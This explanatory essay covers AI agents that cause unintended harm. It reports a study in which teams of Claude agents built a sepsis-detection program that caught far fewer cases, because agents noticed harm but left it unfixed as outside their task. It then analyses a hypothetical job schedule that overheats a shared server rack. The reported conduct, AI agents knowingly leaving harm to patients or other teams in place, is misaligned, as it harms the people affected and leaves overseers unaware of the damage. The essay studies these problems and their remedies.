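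Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But the gap doesn't always grow with capability. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points.

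Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents did. Across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. The difference was 18 points among runs that were alike in testing, 17 among runs that were also alike in noticing harm, and 4 after also accounting for attempts at a fix.

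The biggest drop came at the end, which suggests that agents often noticed a problem but left it alone because it was outside their part of the work. However, the order of the steps affects how much of the gap this kind of calculation attributes to each one. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

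Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility. The best remedy combined a safety document, which the manager wrote at the start, with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change anyone's code. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

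### A heat hazard that nobody has thought of

The overheated rack is a hard case for all these methods because the designer never imagined that a job schedule could shut down other teams' work. An impact penalty could catch the problem even if no one had an opinion about heat, as long as its measure of change responds to heat or its consequences. Methods that infer objections must also detect heat or its consequences, and they need evidence that people would object to them.

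For inverse reward design to work here, temperature must be among the features that a candidate reward can count, and the agent must be able to predict that its schedule will raise the temperature. The agent must also know which environment the designer had in mind. In that environment, schedules barely affected temperature, so rewards that punish heat fit her choice as well as rewards that ignore it, and a cautious agent would keep the rack cool. But the method assumes that her reward leads to roughly what she wants in the environment she imagined. If the agent mistakes the real training servers for that environment, it would take the overheating that her reward causes there as a sign that she approves of it.

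The state of the room could help an agent infer that people object to ordinary heat, since paying to run the chillers is good evidence that someone wants the servers cool. It would help less with a hazard that has never come up. Nobody has tried to prevent such a hazard yet, so its absence is as uninformative as the unbroken vase in the far corner. To ask about heat before acting, an agent would need to have temperature on its list of features and predict that its plan would change the temperature.

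A language-model agent may know enough about cooling to work out that eight heavy jobs are too many for one rack, even if nobody has listed heat as a concern or considered that rack. To work this out, it needs to know where the jobs will run and how much power they draw, and it has to think of adding up the heat. It then has to treat the other teams' lost work as a reason to give up 25 points. Kutasov and colleagues describe training aimed at this last step, and their tests don't measure the earlier ones.

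Reinforcement learning could also bypass the agent's judgement. If a model had learned to bunch its jobs without representing the heat, its principles about harming others would not affect how it scheduled them. Prompting it to review the physical consequences of each schedule might reveal the problem, but somebody would have to think to ask.

The hazard is even harder to see when the work is divided among agents. If eight agents each start one heavy job on the same rack, each job is ordinary and only the combined load is dangerous. A safety lead could notice this by checking the load on the whole rack, but a safety document would help only if its author had thought of heat or had told someone to measure the jobs' combined effect on the machines.
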